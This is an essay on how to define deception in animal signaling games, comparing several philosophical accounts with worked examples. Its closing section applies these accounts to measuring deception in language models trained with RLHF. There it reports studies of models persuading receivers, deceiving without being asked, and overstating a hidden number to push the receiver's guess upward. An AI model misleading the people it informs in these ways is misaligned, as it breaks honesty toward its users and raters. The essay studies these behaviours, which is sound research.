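Suppose a = 1, b = 0.6, d = 0.4, r = 0.5 and c = 0.1. Then c + rd is 0.3, which is less than b, so healthy animals have a reason to signal. Raising c to 0.4 would remove that reason, and only needy animals would signal. For only healthy animals to signal, rd − c would have to rise from 0.1 to between b and a, which is a much larger change. The signal therefore means "I am needy", and it is false when a healthy animal sends it.

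The rule works equally well for the males' display in the costly-signal game. Raising the display's cost for low-quality males from 1/2 to 1 makes honest signaling an equilibrium. The display therefore means "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male gives it.

The firefly case is harder. It has three states (mate, predator and nothing) but only two signals, so it has no separating equilibrium. Either mates or predators could use a third signal if there were one, and the females' present behavior doesn't favor either choice, since both always flash. The males' behavior could break the tie, because they approach flashes now and could continue to do so if mates kept the flash, which would then mean "mate".

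Birch admits a similar difficulty in a game with 100 states and 99 signals, where 98 signals each identify one state and the last covers the remaining two. No separating equilibrium is clearly the nearest, yet it would be strange to deny that those 98 signals have any content.

One could instead merge states until the signals match them. If the firefly's states are only "mate" and "no mate", and flashing harms predators more than it helps them, there is a separating equilibrium in which the flash means "mate". But merging enough states turns almost any code into a separating one, and dividing them finely enough makes separation practically impossible. Birch calls this the partition problem and offers no solution. One could merge only states that give the same payoffs in all circumstances, but in nature payoffs vary with small details of the environment.

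Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest separating equilibrium may be far from what the animals do. In their example, the players have the same interests and there are three equally likely states. The sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3, it sends signal 3 99 percent of the time and signal 2 otherwise. The receiver nearly always answers signal 1 with the act for state 1, and always answers signals 2 and 3 with the act for state 3.

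At the nearest separating equilibrium, the sender uses each signal only in the state with the same number. Under Birch's rule, signal 2 therefore means "state 2". But the sender actually uses it only in state 3, so it would be false every time it is sent, even though no player has a reason to mislead another.

The result is the same if the sender splits state 3 almost evenly, using signal 3 in 51 percent of cases and signal 2 in 49 percent. Measured by the sender's probabilities, this equilibrium is at a distance of 1.57, while the one that pairs signal 3 with state 2 and signal 2 with state 3 is at 1.59. Both signals earn the same payoff in state 3, so selection does not stop the proportions from drifting. If they drifted to 49 and 51 percent, the two signals would swap contents even though receivers still treated them alike.

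### Content from shared benefit

Shea and colleagues look for content in what keeps a signal in use. A signal's functional content records how much each state contributes to making the signal worthwhile for both players. Its calculation has four steps:

- find each player's baseline, which is its average payoff if the receiver takes its best act without any signals;
- find the states in which the sender uses the signal and both players get more than their baselines;
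- in each of these states, multiply the smaller of the two gains by the posterior probability of the state;
- divide the results by their total, so that they sum to 1.

If the receiver always answers signal M with act a, the value for state S before the final division is

x(S) = P(S|M) × min[u(S, a) − u0, v(S, a) − v0],

where u and v are the sender's and receiver's payoffs and u0 and v0 their baselines. If either player fails to exceed its baseline in S, x(S) is zero. If the receiver mixes acts, one averages over them. The content in words is the disjunction of the states with values above zero.

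In the costly-signal game, females would refuse every male if there were no signals, so both baselines are 1. At the hybrid equilibrium, females accept the display half the time, which gives the following average payoffs:

| Male who displays | Male's payoff, after the cost | Female's payoff | Both above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1.25 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Low quality | 1 | 0.5 | No |

The smaller gain with a high-quality male is 0.25 and his posterior probability is 1/2, so the high-quality state has a value of 0.125. The low-quality state has a value of zero. Dividing both values by 0.125 gives the functional content <1, 0>, or "high quality", while the posteriors are <1/2, 1/2>. The display is therefore false when a low-quality male sends it.

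The free signal has no functional content, because females respond to it by refusing and neither player does better than its baseline. A low-quality male who does not bluff therefore conveys no functional content about his quality, although his behavior reveals it completely. Shea and colleagues find this acceptable because the free signal is more like the absence of a signal.

For the pooling code, the rule gives the intended result. The baselines are 4 for the female and 6.67 for the male. At the beach they get 10 and 8, whether she is terrestrial or amphibious. Both states have the same value, so signal 1 means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true.

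Skyrms and Barrett apply the rule to the fireflies. They assume that a male who sees no flash stays where he is, since he would not know which blade of grass to approach. Receptive *Photinus* females and hungry *Photuris* females both gain when he approaches, but he gains only if the female is a receptive *Photinus*. Both sides benefit only in that state, so the flash means "*Photinus* female, ready to mate".

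This result depends partly on what is assumed about the male. Suppose he meets a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and an empty place with probability 1/2. Approaching gains him 1 with a mate, loses him 1 on average with a predator and loses him 0.1 at an empty place. Without signals, he would do better to approach everything than to stay still, so the baselines must assume that he does. If his approach is worth 1 to a mate and 10 to a predator, the sender's baseline is 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 10 = 2. A mate's gain of 1 is below this baseline, so the flash has no functional content. The problem is that the baseline averages the payoffs of two species as if they belonged to one animal.

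### When a helpful signal comes out false

The baseline also affects signals between players with identical interests. Shea and colleagues discuss a game with three equally likely states but only two signals. Both players receive these payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The sender and receiver do best if the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2 and signal 2 in state 3, and the receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1 and to signal 2 with act 3. Without signals, the receiver's best act would be act 3, which would give them both an average payoff of 4. With signals, they also get 4 in state 2, which is no better than that baseline, so the functional content of signal 1 is only "state 1".

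Shea and colleagues write that, of the cases discussed so far in their paper, only the costly-signal game contains false content. By their own rule, however, signal 1 is false here whenever the sender uses it in state 2. The sender is cooperative and isn't deceiving anyone, since it gains nothing from the receiver's ignorance, so it is odd to call its signal false. Raising the payoff for act 1 in state 2 by only 0.1, from 4 to 4.1, would leave the baseline unchanged but make the content "state 1 or state 2", which is true.

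The same thing can happen in Skyrms and Barrett's example against Birch. Functional content there gives signal 1 the meaning "state 1" alone, because the receiver performs the right act in state 2 only 1 percent of the time, well below the one-third success rate possible without signals. Skyrms and Barrett expect functional content to agree with their own view that signal 1 means "state 1 or state 2", but the two accounts agree only if the receiver chooses each of the two acts more than a third of the time.

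In other games, useful signals have no functional content. Bergstrom and Lachmann found separating equilibria of the Philip Sidney game in which signaling reduces payoffs so much that both players do worse than they would without signals. The signals identify the state perfectly, but no state gives both players more than their baselines. Shea and colleagues suggest that using a baseline from some nearby, worse situation might give such signals functional content, but leave the question open.

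In another example, from a referee, the players can always get 2 each by ignoring the signals. After signal 1, the receiver's act gives 5 to the sender and nothing to the receiver in one state, and the reverse in another equally likely state. Both average 2.5, so they do better with the signal, but they never both gain in the same state. Merging the two states would solve the problem, but it is hard to say when merging is legitimate, since it could also make every case of partial pooling look like perfect signaling.

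Shea and colleagues also restrict functional content to systems at an equilibrium that selection maintains. When the first mutant predators flash, males have not yet adapted, so the population is not at such an equilibrium. Strictly, then, the flash has no functional content when it misleads males most. Skyrms and Barrett read the account more loosely and apply it to populations far from equilibrium. Their reading covers the mutants' flashes, but it no longer ties a signal's content to the stability of its use.

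In *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Withrington criticizes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's related theory that a signal represents the conditions that make the receiver's response beneficial. A vervet monkey gains nothing by fleeing from a leopard that has just eaten, unless the leopard has cubs to feed. On Millikan's theory, the leopard alarm would therefore mean something like "carnivore that is hungry or has cubs", although vervets cannot tell such leopards from others and biologists report no such meaning. Functional content has the same problem if a modeler treats hungry and well-fed leopards as separate states.

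Withrington also requires the content to be something that normally causes the sender to signal. Leopards cause alarms because of how they look and move, not because they are hungry, so the call means "leopard". This requirement restores one thing that functional content left out, the connection between the signal and what the sender responds to.

### Content from contexts of common interest

Skyrms and Barrett's own proposal, which needs no baseline, separates the state that the sender observes from the context in which the players meet. For the fireflies, the context is the female's species and the state is whether she is interested in the male. In some contexts both players want the same thing, so they are essentially playing one of Lewis's games. A signal's content is the information it carries at equilibrium in those contexts. *Photinus* females flash when they are ready to mate, so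 the flash means "receptive *Photinus* female", even when a *Photuris* female sends it.

On this view, a signal's meaning doesn't depend on how common its false uses are. The boy who cries wolf adds nothing to the meaning of "wolf", however often he does it. Vendors of fake Louis Vuitton handbags may account for most uses of the name without changing what it means. Skyrms and Barrett think dictionary writers tacitly follow the same rule.

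Their simulation of alarm calls shows how a signal could acquire its meaning in one context and then be used to lie in another. The players learn with urns, as in the earlier trial-and-error model. In the first stage, a predator is present half the time, and both players succeed if the receiver flees when there is a predator and doesn't flee when there isn't. After a million plays, more than 99 percent of runs had a success rate above 80 percent.

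In the second stage, the sender also learns when to replace its usual signal with the alarm. On a quarter of plays, there is no predator and the sender can get food by scaring the receiver away. The sender gave a false alarm on about 90 percent of these plays. In about 97 percent of runs, the receiver still came close to its best possible success rate of 75 percent. When chances to lie were much more common, false alarms eventually made the alarm meaningless. The sender often failed to learn when to lie if those chances were too rare.

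If the sender lies whenever it safely can, a predator is present for two out of three alarms. A receiver that knows this assigns the correct probability to a predator, but the common-interest rule still gives the alarm the content "predator", so one alarm in three is false.

The rule is hard to apply when common-interest contexts are imperfect or missing. A cautious buyer may distrust even an honest mechanic, and villagers may stop hurrying when they hear "wolf". In these imperfect cases, Skyrms and Barrett follow Birch and take the content from a separating equilibrium, provided that behavior in the common-interest context is close to it. If there is no such context, they accept that their proposal "has nothing to say about meaning". Two poker players have opposite interests in every hand, so under this rule a large bet has no content, and a bluff is not false even though it is a standard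 example of deception.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to the costly-signal game. The players have common interests only when the male is of high quality, but his quality is also the state the display is supposed to signal. The common-interest context therefore contains only one state, and the display carries no information in it. "High quality" could still count as part of the content because it is true throughout that context, just as "*Photinus*" is part of the content of the flash. A signal could then mean something about which it carries no information in the context that gives it its meaning.

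The firefly example also raises the question of which animals belong in the same game. Withrington reports a debate over whether a predator's flash can have the same content as a mate's, given that predators and their victims have no history of cooperation. Skyrms and Barrett treat the two species as types of a single sender. This assumption makes the flash the same signal in both cases, but it does not resolve doubts about whether it is the same.

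### How the accounts disagree

The predator's flash can be false under all three accounts, but the accounts differ on signals in other games. The last row of the table covers the game in which cooperative players have only two signals for three states.

| Signal | Nearest separating equilibrium | Functional content | Common-interest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator's flash, after males adapt | "Mate", false, if the males' response breaks the tie | "Mate", false, if males stay put without a signal | "Mate", false |
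| Low-quality male's display | "High quality", false | "High quality", false | False only if the context counts as content |
| Amphibious female's signal 1, pooling code | No definite content | "Terrestrial or amphibious", true | No content |
| Amphibious female's signal 1, mixed code | "Terrestrial", false | "Terrestrial or amphibious", true | No content |
| Cooperative sender's signal 1 in state 2 | "State 1", false, if the receiver's response breaks the tie | "State 1", false | "State 1 or state 2", true |

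The definitions disagree most clearly about the mixed code. Most females who send signal 1 are terrestrial, and in the nearest separating equilibrium all of them are. By Birch's rule, an amphibious female who sends it therefore falsely claims to be terrestrial. The accuracy test also counts her signal as misleading. Functional content depends on payoffs instead, and the male does well at the beach with either type. The common-interest rule gives no answer, because males and females prefer different places whenever the female is terrestrial or amphibious.

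The fourth account comes from the 2021 paper in which Fallis and Lewis changed their position on mimicry. The receiver of a mimic's signal learns something true, that he faces either the real thing or a mimic, so on the traditional definition the mimic does not seem to mislead him. Fallis and Lewis use a new account of propositional content to explain how the mimic misleads him.

Fallis and Lewis also argue that earlier accounts of deception and of content are wrong about whether certain signals are deceptive. The table supports the general point, since at most one of the conflicting results for the mixed code can be right. Fallis and Lewis's treatment extends to animals that resemble objects. According to Artiga and Paternotte, they can model a stick insect's disguise as a signal because they regard twigs as "degenerate senders" with constant interests.

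### What the repair costs

Skyrms thought it important that his 2010 definition was "information-based, rather than depending on imputed propositional content that is false". Artiga and Paternotte quote this remark but conclude that a definition of deception does need false content. Their earlier definition required a deceptive state to have the function of misinforming. Critics pointed out that this excludes insects if misinforming means causing a false belief, and counts merely withholding information as deception if it means what Skyrms meant. Artiga and Paternotte now require the receiver to have a false representation, which they think is possible even for simple animals.

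They also hold that no account of deception can be purely informational. Birch's account and the common-interest rule can be called informational only in a wider sense, because both use the information that a signal carries in some other situation. This wider sense gives up much of what made Skyrms's approach attractive. A biologist can estimate how often animals give a call with and without a predator nearby. Applying Birch's rule also requires knowing what would happen if calling reduced the caller's fitness more, and applying the common-interest rule requires knowing in which encounters the animals' interests coincide.

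Functional content requires fewer new facts, because it is defined using the payoffs, the prior probabilities and the players' strategies, which Skyrms's definition also uses. Its drawback is that information plays almost no part in deciding whether a signal is false. The posteriors determine how much weight each state gets, but a state is excluded from the content only if the sender never uses the signal in that state or if one of the players does not benefit.

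Shea and colleagues build a definition of deception on this account of content, requiring false content, a benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver. These requirements turn out not to be independent if we measure benefit and harm against Shea and colleagues' baselines and the receiver always responds to the signal in the same way. If the signal is false in some state, at least one player does not exceed its baseline there, so if the sender does, the receiver does not. Conversely, if the sender gains and the receiver loses in some state, that state cannot be part of the signal's content, so any content the signal has must be false there.

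Requiring false content therefore adds only one condition to those on payoffs, that the signal benefit both players in some other state. This may explain why Birch found it puzzling to require both false content and a loss to the receiver. The resulting definition closely resembles Maynard Smith and Harper's, in which a deceiver exploits a response that usually benefits the receiver, even though theirs does not mention content.

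Someone who wants to keep Skyrms's definition could use the earlier result that the amphibious female in the pooling code does not harm the male if his cost is measured against his average payoff without signals. With that baseline, she would not deceive him, while the predatory firefly and the bluffing male would still count as deceivers when the receiver responds as they want. Changing the baseline therefore separates the predator from the female who withholds her type, without any claim about what their signals mean. However, it does not explain what the male firefly gets wrong when he has the odds right, and it still faces the problems of choosing a baseline.

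## Single uses, deviant senders and failed attempts

The definitions so far mostly apply to a signal sent in a particular state, such as an amphibious female's signal 1. But people also describe a single lie as deceptive, or a person who often lies. With the capuchin monkeys' false alarms, a biologist could apply the word to any of these:

- one false alarm on one afternoon;
- the alarm call whenever a monkey gives it with no predator near;
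- one monkey's habit of giving false alarms;
- the way the whole group uses the call.

Philosophers call a single event a token and the kind of event it belongs to a type. A type can benefit senders on the whole even if most of its tokens achieve nothing. For example, most capuchins that hear an alarm near contested food stay where they are.

Skyrms's definition is about a type, because a sender can send misinformation "systematically" only by sending it repeatedly. But his tests for benefit and cost apply to single uses, since they compare the outcome of one act in one state with the outcome of another. This difference causes trouble when the same signal sometimes works and sometimes fails, though not when the receiver always responds in the same way, as in the pooling code.

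In Skyrms's sentence, the word "systematically" describes the sending. Artiga and Paternotte apply it to the payoffs as well, so senders must systematically send signals of this type to their own benefit and the receiver's detriment. A false alarm that every listener ignores brings the caller no benefit, so it is not deceptive on Skyrms's wording, however regularly monkeys give such alarms. It can still be deceptive on Artiga and Paternotte's wording, provided that alarms of this type generally benefit the caller.

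### Senders who depart from the common use

Neither version considers who sends the signal. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, makes this central by defining deception relative to a population of senders. The receiver knows how the average sender uses each signal but not how a particular sender does. As Fallis and Lewis set out the definition, sender G misuses signal M in state S if

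P(S | M from G) > P(S | M from the population), and
P(S′ | M from the population) > P(S′ | M from G) for some false state S′.

A receiver who assumes G is an average sender assigns a lower probability to the true state, and a higher probability to a false one, than a receiver who knows G's habits. Misuse is deception if it also meets Skyrms's conditions on the payoffs.

McWhirter's applications include chicks begging for food. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chick is hungry half the time. The average chick begs whenever it is hungry and 20 percent of the time when it is not. A begging chick is then hungry with probability 0.83, and the parent feeds it. One greedy chick begs 80 percent of the time when it isn't hungry, so it is hungry only with probability 0.56 when it begs. When this chick begs without being hungry, it meets both conditions. Given begging, the probability of the true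 state, "not hungry", is 0.44 for this chick and 0.17 for the average one, and the probability of "hungry" is 0.56 instead of 0.83. The chick also gets food that the parent would have refused if it had known the chick wasn't hungry.

The payoff conditions are necessary here. A chick that begs less often than average when full is more likely than average to be hungry when it begs. Its begging when hungry therefore also counts as misuse, but the chick gains nothing from the parent's ignorance, because the parent would feed it even if it knew the chick was hungry.

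McWhirter looks at the population because a signal such as signal 1 of the pooling code can raise the probability of a false state without anyone using it deceptively. All females use the signal the same way, and males have learned to respond to that use. This isn't deception on McWhirter's definition, because no one is misusing the signal.

But the definition also fails to count an average chick as deceptive when it begs on a full stomach. This chick lowers the probability of "not hungry" from 0.5 to 0.17 and gets the same food as the greedy one. Fallis and Lewis make this objection using the mixed code. If every female follows this code, no sender departs from the population's use. Yet an amphibious female who sends signal 1 misleads the male, and the signal is part of an equilibrium. They conclude that deception does not require misuse.

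They also argue that misuse is not enough for deception, even with a better test of sender benefit. Suppose signal 1 from an average sender changes the probabilities of three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). One deviant always sends it in states 1 and 2 and never in state 3, so her use of it gives probabilities of (1/2, 1/2, 0). When she sends it in state 1, both of McWhirter's conditions hold, since 1/2 is greater than 2/5 and 1/5 is greater than 0. The receiver doesn't know her habits, but his probability for the true state still rises from 1/3 to 2/5. She counts as misusing the signal only because her use of it is more informative than other senders' use.

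A defender of McWhirter could reject the objection about the mixed code by denying that a uniform population can mislead a receiver who knows how it behaves. That reply does not help with the informative deviant, and an extension of her case creates a larger problem. In the symmetrical game used earlier to illustrate universal deception, each state has two possible signals. Half of the senders could always use one of them, and the other half the other:

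| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the senders | A | B | C |
| The other half | C | A | B |

Every sender has a different signal for each state. Receivers cannot tell the two groups apart, so states 1 and 2 are equally likely given signal A, and receivers choose the compromise act. Each sender misuses every signal. For example, when a sender from the first group sends A in state 1, the probability of state 1 given A is 1 for that sender but 1/2 for the population. The payoffs still meet Skyrms's conditions, so all signals are deceptive on McWhirter's definition. If each sender instead chose at random between the two signals in each state, there would be no misuse and no deception, even though receivers would get each signal as often in each state as before.

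This shows one way a definition based on deviation can allow universal deception at equilibrium, a result that McWhirter's *Deception and Formal Models of Communication* presents as an answer to Kant. It also shows that misuse measures what receivers lose by not knowing who sent a signal. That loss is worth measuring in species whose members recognize one another, such as Siberian jays, which respond more strongly to former group members. But a receiver can be unaware of who sent a signal without being misled.

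The definition also requires a sender whose state can change, as a chick's hunger does. An amphibious female is always amphibious, so a male who knew her would be certain of her type whatever she sent. Even her signal 1 in the pooling code would then count as misuse. To avoid this, "sender" must mean a strategy that covers all states, not an individual animal.

McWhirter's test requires only information about how a population uses its signals at a single time, so it can classify the sudden mutation that Artiga and Paternotte call a collective error as deception.

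### Attempts that fail

An attempt to deceive can fail whether or not the sender behaves like other senders. In the costly-signal game, females refuse half of the males who display. A low-quality male whose bluff fails gets 0.5, because displaying reduces his payoff, and the female gets 1, as she would if she knew his quality. The bluff neither benefits him nor harms her, so a test applied to this one outcome does not count it as deception.

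Shea and colleagues accept this result. They treat "deception" as a success term, like "persuasion", because their definition requires actual benefit and actual harm. If the female refuses, the male has only attempted to deceive her. They define attempted deception as sending a signal with false content that could benefit the sender at the receiver's expense.

This agrees with ordinary usage in many cases, but it is unclear whether the female who refuses has escaped deception or only the harm it would have caused. The display lowers the probability that the male is of low quality whether or not she accepts him. By the accuracy test, he therefore misleads her exactly as much as he misleads a female who accepts, and his bluff fails only in its effect on her behavior.

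A lucky mistake can meet the requirement of success. Suppose a monkey mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives the alarm, the others flee, and the caller eats their food. The alarm is false, the caller benefits and the others lose, so the call meets all of Shea and colleagues' conditions. In a signaling game, this call and a calculated false alarm are the same signal sent in the same state.

### Payoffs averaged over many uses

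Averaging payoffs over many uses puts successful and failed bluffs in the same category. If a call lowers the caller's payoff by c, and succeeds with probability p in gaining g, the caller benefits on average when pg > c. Suppose the food adds 5 to the caller's payoff, the call subtracts 0.1, and it works 8 percent of the time. The average gain is 0.08 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.3, so even a failed call belongs to a type that benefits its senders on average. Averaging fits the word "systematically", and the average payoff is close to what selection and learning respond to.

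However, it makes whether a call is deceptive depend on how often other calls succeed. If listeners became so skeptical that only 1 percent of calls worked, callers would lose 0.05 on average. A call that succeeded would then not be deceptive, although the monkey that fled would still lose its food.

The average also depends on which uses one includes. False alarms may benefit callers near contested food but not elsewhere, and a monkey's honest mistakes may or may not belong in the calculation. A lie told only once has no average, and using what the liar expects to gain instead would bring back the mental states that Skyrms's definition was meant to avoid.

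At an equilibrium where senders use two signals in the same state, the average benefit can disappear. A low-quality male gets 1 on average from either signal. If the female knew his quality, he would get 1 without displaying, or 0.5 if he displayed, because the display itself lowers his payoff. He benefits on average only compared with 0.5, so averaging does not remove the need to choose a baseline.

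### A function that can go unfulfilled

Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition does not depend on payoffs. A state (which may be a signal, a body part or a behavior) is deceptive if and only if

- it has the function of causing a misinformative state in the receiver, and
- it causes one.

A function is an effect that explains why something exists. A screwdriver that nobody has ever used still has the function of turning screws, because someone made it for that purpose. When a monkey gives an alarm call because it wrongly believes a predator is near, the call causes misinformation. But monkeys don't have the call because it causes misinformation, so the false alarm is an error and not deception.

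Artiga and Paternotte explain failed attempts by noting that something can have a function without performing it. A failed attempt meets only the first of their two conditions. In their human example, President Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to, but it deceived only those who believed him. A single utterance can therefore deceive some listeners and fail to deceive others.

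A functional account can also separate two ways of failing. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, distinguishes a behavior's function from its result. When aggressive behavior does not drive a predator away, a hognose snake rolls over, opens its mouth and plays dead. The function of this behavior is to mislead, and its result is that predators leave. If a predator takes the snake for dead but eats it anyway, the behavior has performed its function without producing the usual result. Krstić's definition requires misleading, so this predator has been deceived, whereas Shea and colleagues would call this an attempt.

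Artiga and Paternotte revise their definition in *Deception as Mimicry*. A trait now counts as deceptive if its function is to cause the same representation in the receiver as some model would, but with false content, and to do so by partially copying that model. A stick insect copies a twig, and a liar copies the statement that an honest speaker would make. When they restate their earlier definition, they leave out the condition that the receiver actually be misinformed. The new definition also lacks this condition, and they do not discuss the change.

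The omission makes sense if the definition is about traits. A stick insect's shape is still deceptive when a bird spots the insect, even though the insect has not deceived that bird. In ordinary English, the adjective "deceptive" can describe a type that sometimes fails, but the verb "deceive" implies success.

The next table applies the proposals to alarms given when no predator is near. In all rows except the last, the caller is trying to get food. The column for average payoffs assumes that such calls benefit callers overall.

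| What happens | Shea and colleagues | Average payoffs | Function, with success required | Function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listener flees and loses its food | Deception | Deceptive type | Deception | Deceptive |
| The listener believes the call but stays | Attempt | Deceptive type | Deception | Deceptive |
| The listener doesn't believe the call | Attempt | Deceptive type | Attempt | Deceptive |
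| The caller has made a mistake, but the listener flees and loses its food | Deception, if the caller gains | Depends on which calls one includes | Error | Error |

Only the functional accounts reliably separate a mistaken alarm from a calculated one. To do so, they must distinguish a call given to get food from the same call given in error. Krstić does this by relating a behavior's function to its context. Kitui, a low-ranking vervet monkey, gave leopard alarms when a new male tried to join his group, which sent the other monkeys into the trees and kept the rival out. In that context, the call's function was to mislead. If Kitui had mistaken a bush for a leopard, Krstić argues, neither a functional nor a signaling-based definition would count the call as deceptive. But the signaling-based definition gives this result only if one groups the mistake with his honest alarms, because his false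 alarms, taken as one type, benefit him systematically.

Another possible objection to the functional definition is that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire a function, since receivers keep evolving better defenses. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a function depends only on why selection has recently maintained a trait. A trait can therefore have a function even if it loses its advantage when it becomes common or never spreads to the whole population.

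### Deception without signals

Artiga and Paternotte also doubt that signaling games are the right starting point, because many organisms deceive without sending signals. Passionflowers have structures that look like butterfly eggs about to hatch, and *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat passionflowers, avoid the plants. A cichlid fish in Lake Malawi plays dead to attract small scavengers, then attacks them. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with a rival and afterward limped only when that rival was around.

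On Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, a signal works because the receiver has also evolved a response to it. A bird that overlooks a stick insect has not evolved a response to stick insects, and the disguise works because the bird fails to respond to the insect as prey. Calling the disguise a signal would blur the distinction between signals and cues. A cue, such as the longer days that trigger flowering in some plants, provides information but did not evolve to do so.

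The objection has limited force against the mathematics. Bayes' rule applies to anything a receiver can observe, which is why Fallis and Lewis can treat even twigs as senders. If a twig-like appearance lowers the probability that an object is edible, that appearance misleads a bird looking at an edible insect, whether or not we call it a signal. Artiga and Paternotte agree that things other than signals can carry misinformation in Skyrms's sense, and that deception may evolve in much the same way with or without signals. They therefore do not regard the objection as decisive.

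Artiga and Paternotte put more weight on what the models leave out. A signaling game includes states, signals, acts, strategies and payoffs, but usually not how the receiver represents the world. A definition that uses only these elements must define deception through false signals, benefits, costs or changes in behavior. They argue that none of these is necessary for deception, since it may harm the deceiver, benefit the receiver or leave the receiver's behavior unchanged.

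A signal need not be false to deceive either, as their example of a double bluff shows. A speaker knows that a road is dangerous and that the listener distrusts everything the speaker says. The speaker says that the road is dangerous, so the listener concludes that it is safe.

A deceptive statement need not be false in ordinary language, and Skyrms's misinformation condition does not require it to be. Suppose half of all roads are dangerous, but only a fifth of the roads the speaker calls dangerous actually are. The warning then lowers the probability of danger from 1/2 to 1/5. If the road is dangerous, the statement is true but carries misinformation, and it misleads the listener on every accuracy measure.

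The example is a more serious problem if the listener's distrust is unfounded. If the speaker has always told the truth, the probability of danger given the warning, calculated from the speaker's past statements, is 1. The formal tests therefore count the warning as perfectly informative, although the listener believes the opposite. A modeler could use the listener's own probabilities instead of frequencies, but this has the drawback described earlier for the Sandhills snakes. Artiga and Paternotte are therefore right about single occasions on which the receiver has misjudged the sender. Models of a well-adapted receiver exclude such occasions.

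Artiga and Paternotte's own definition is also limited. It requires a receiver that can represent things falsely, so it covers bacteria only if bacteria have some minimal form of cognition. They hold that if bacteria have none, bacterial signals may resemble deception but are not deceptive. Skyrms's framework avoids this question because it requires no mental life.

### Whether to give up signaling-based definitions

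Krstić (2023), in *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception*, goes further than Artiga and Paternotte by arguing that signaling-based analyses cannot explain a range of cases that two other approaches can, including cases without a signal. One approach defines deception as a kind of manipulation, but manipulation still lacks a satisfactory definition. The other is the 2018 functional analysis, which Krstić considers the best current theory. Krstić grants that signaling-based analyses have some value, but not as general accounts of biological deception.

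This is a good argument against treating a definition for signaling games as a complete theory of deception. It is a weaker reason to stop working on such definitions, because the functional analysis does not explain what it is to mislead. Artiga and Paternotte originally left this open, so one could combine their definition with Skyrms's notion of misinformation or with another. If it is combined with Skyrms's notion, the dispute over the pooling code applies to it too. If it uses false content, as in the revised version, it needs a theory of content, which Artiga and Paternotte suggest game-theoretic work could supply for signals.

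Krstić's summary of the signaling-based view also treats signals that carry misinformation as false. But a signal can carry misinformation in Skyrms's sense and still be true, as the pooling code shows. Arguments against definitions that require false signals therefore don't automatically apply to Skyrms's definition.

Functions are also harder to observe than frequencies and payoffs. Krstić cites women in Renaissance Venice who used belladonna extract to widen their pupils. They wanted to look more attractive, but Krstić argues that wide pupils were attractive because they gave a false impression of sexual interest, so the women deceived others without knowing it. To establish that deception was the function of the practice, one would have to show that the practice persisted because of the false impression, and not simply because people admired large dark eyes.

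## How to measure deception in a trained language model

Frequencies and payoffs are unusually easy to record for a language model. A developer can ask it the same question thousands of times and count the answers, and the payoff that shaped its behavior is a number in the training software. But anyone applying an information-theoretic definition must still decide what counts as the state, the signal and the receiver.

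Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In the standard version, each episode is one prompt and one complete answer, which receives a single score. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes rewards for answers that software can check.

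### From training to a signaling game

In the corresponding signaling game, the language model is the sender, and the receiver is whoever judges or uses its answers. The measurement takes six steps:

1. Fix the states, such as "the answer is correct" and "the answer is wrong".
2. Group the model's outputs into signals, such as confident and hesitant answers.
3. Choose the receiver, such as a rater or a user.
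4. Measure the receiver's probabilities before and after the signal.
5. Take the reward as the sender's payoff.
6. Choose baselines for the sender's benefit and the receiver's cost.

All six steps are open to dispute. The states are clear when a question has a known answer, but many questions have none. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained models to change a receiver's opinion on claims taken from debates. The sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's final opinion, so it measures how persuasive a message is. But when a claim has no agreed answer, nobody can say whether the message moved the receiver away from the truth.

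The sender in a signaling game observes the state. A language model may sound confident about a wrong answer because nothing in it distinguishes that answer from a correct one, and its confident tone is then an error rather than deception. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, therefore require that the truth be available to the model from its training data or its prompt. Their experiments meet this requirement easily because the state is the model's own move in a game and the signal is its message about that move.

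A model rarely writes exactly the same text twice, so its outputs have to be grouped into signals. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the grouping can greatly change the result. In the paper's game, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and benefits if the receiver's guess is somewhat too high. In one condition, GPT-5.5 usually stated exactly which of seven intervals contained the number. The original analysis used the first number in each message, so it treated the 7 in "interval 7" and the 0.51 at the start of a stated interval as values on the same scale. It scored the messages at 0.17, where 1 means that they reveal everything. Decoding each type of message separately raised the score for the same messages to 0.54.

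The choice of receiver matters just as much. Models in this game often overstated the true number by the amount they wanted the receiver to overestimate it. A receiver who took the report literally would be misled, but one fitted to many such messages subtracts the exaggeration. Taylor and Bergen instead ask whether a message would benefit the sender if a credulous receiver acted on it. In RLHF, the receiver could be the human rater, the reward model or the eventual user. The reward model's scoring stays fixed until developers retrain it on new judgments, so it does not adjust to the sender's messages in the meantime.

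One can calculate the receiver's probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to the model's current frequencies, but this assumes that the receiver knows those frequencies. To learn what actual raters believe, one can ask them, infer it from their choices, or have another language model estimate it. Asking raters how likely an answer is to be wrong may make them more suspicious. Inferring their beliefs from their choices is less intrusive, but an approval shows only that the rater's confidence was above some threshold.

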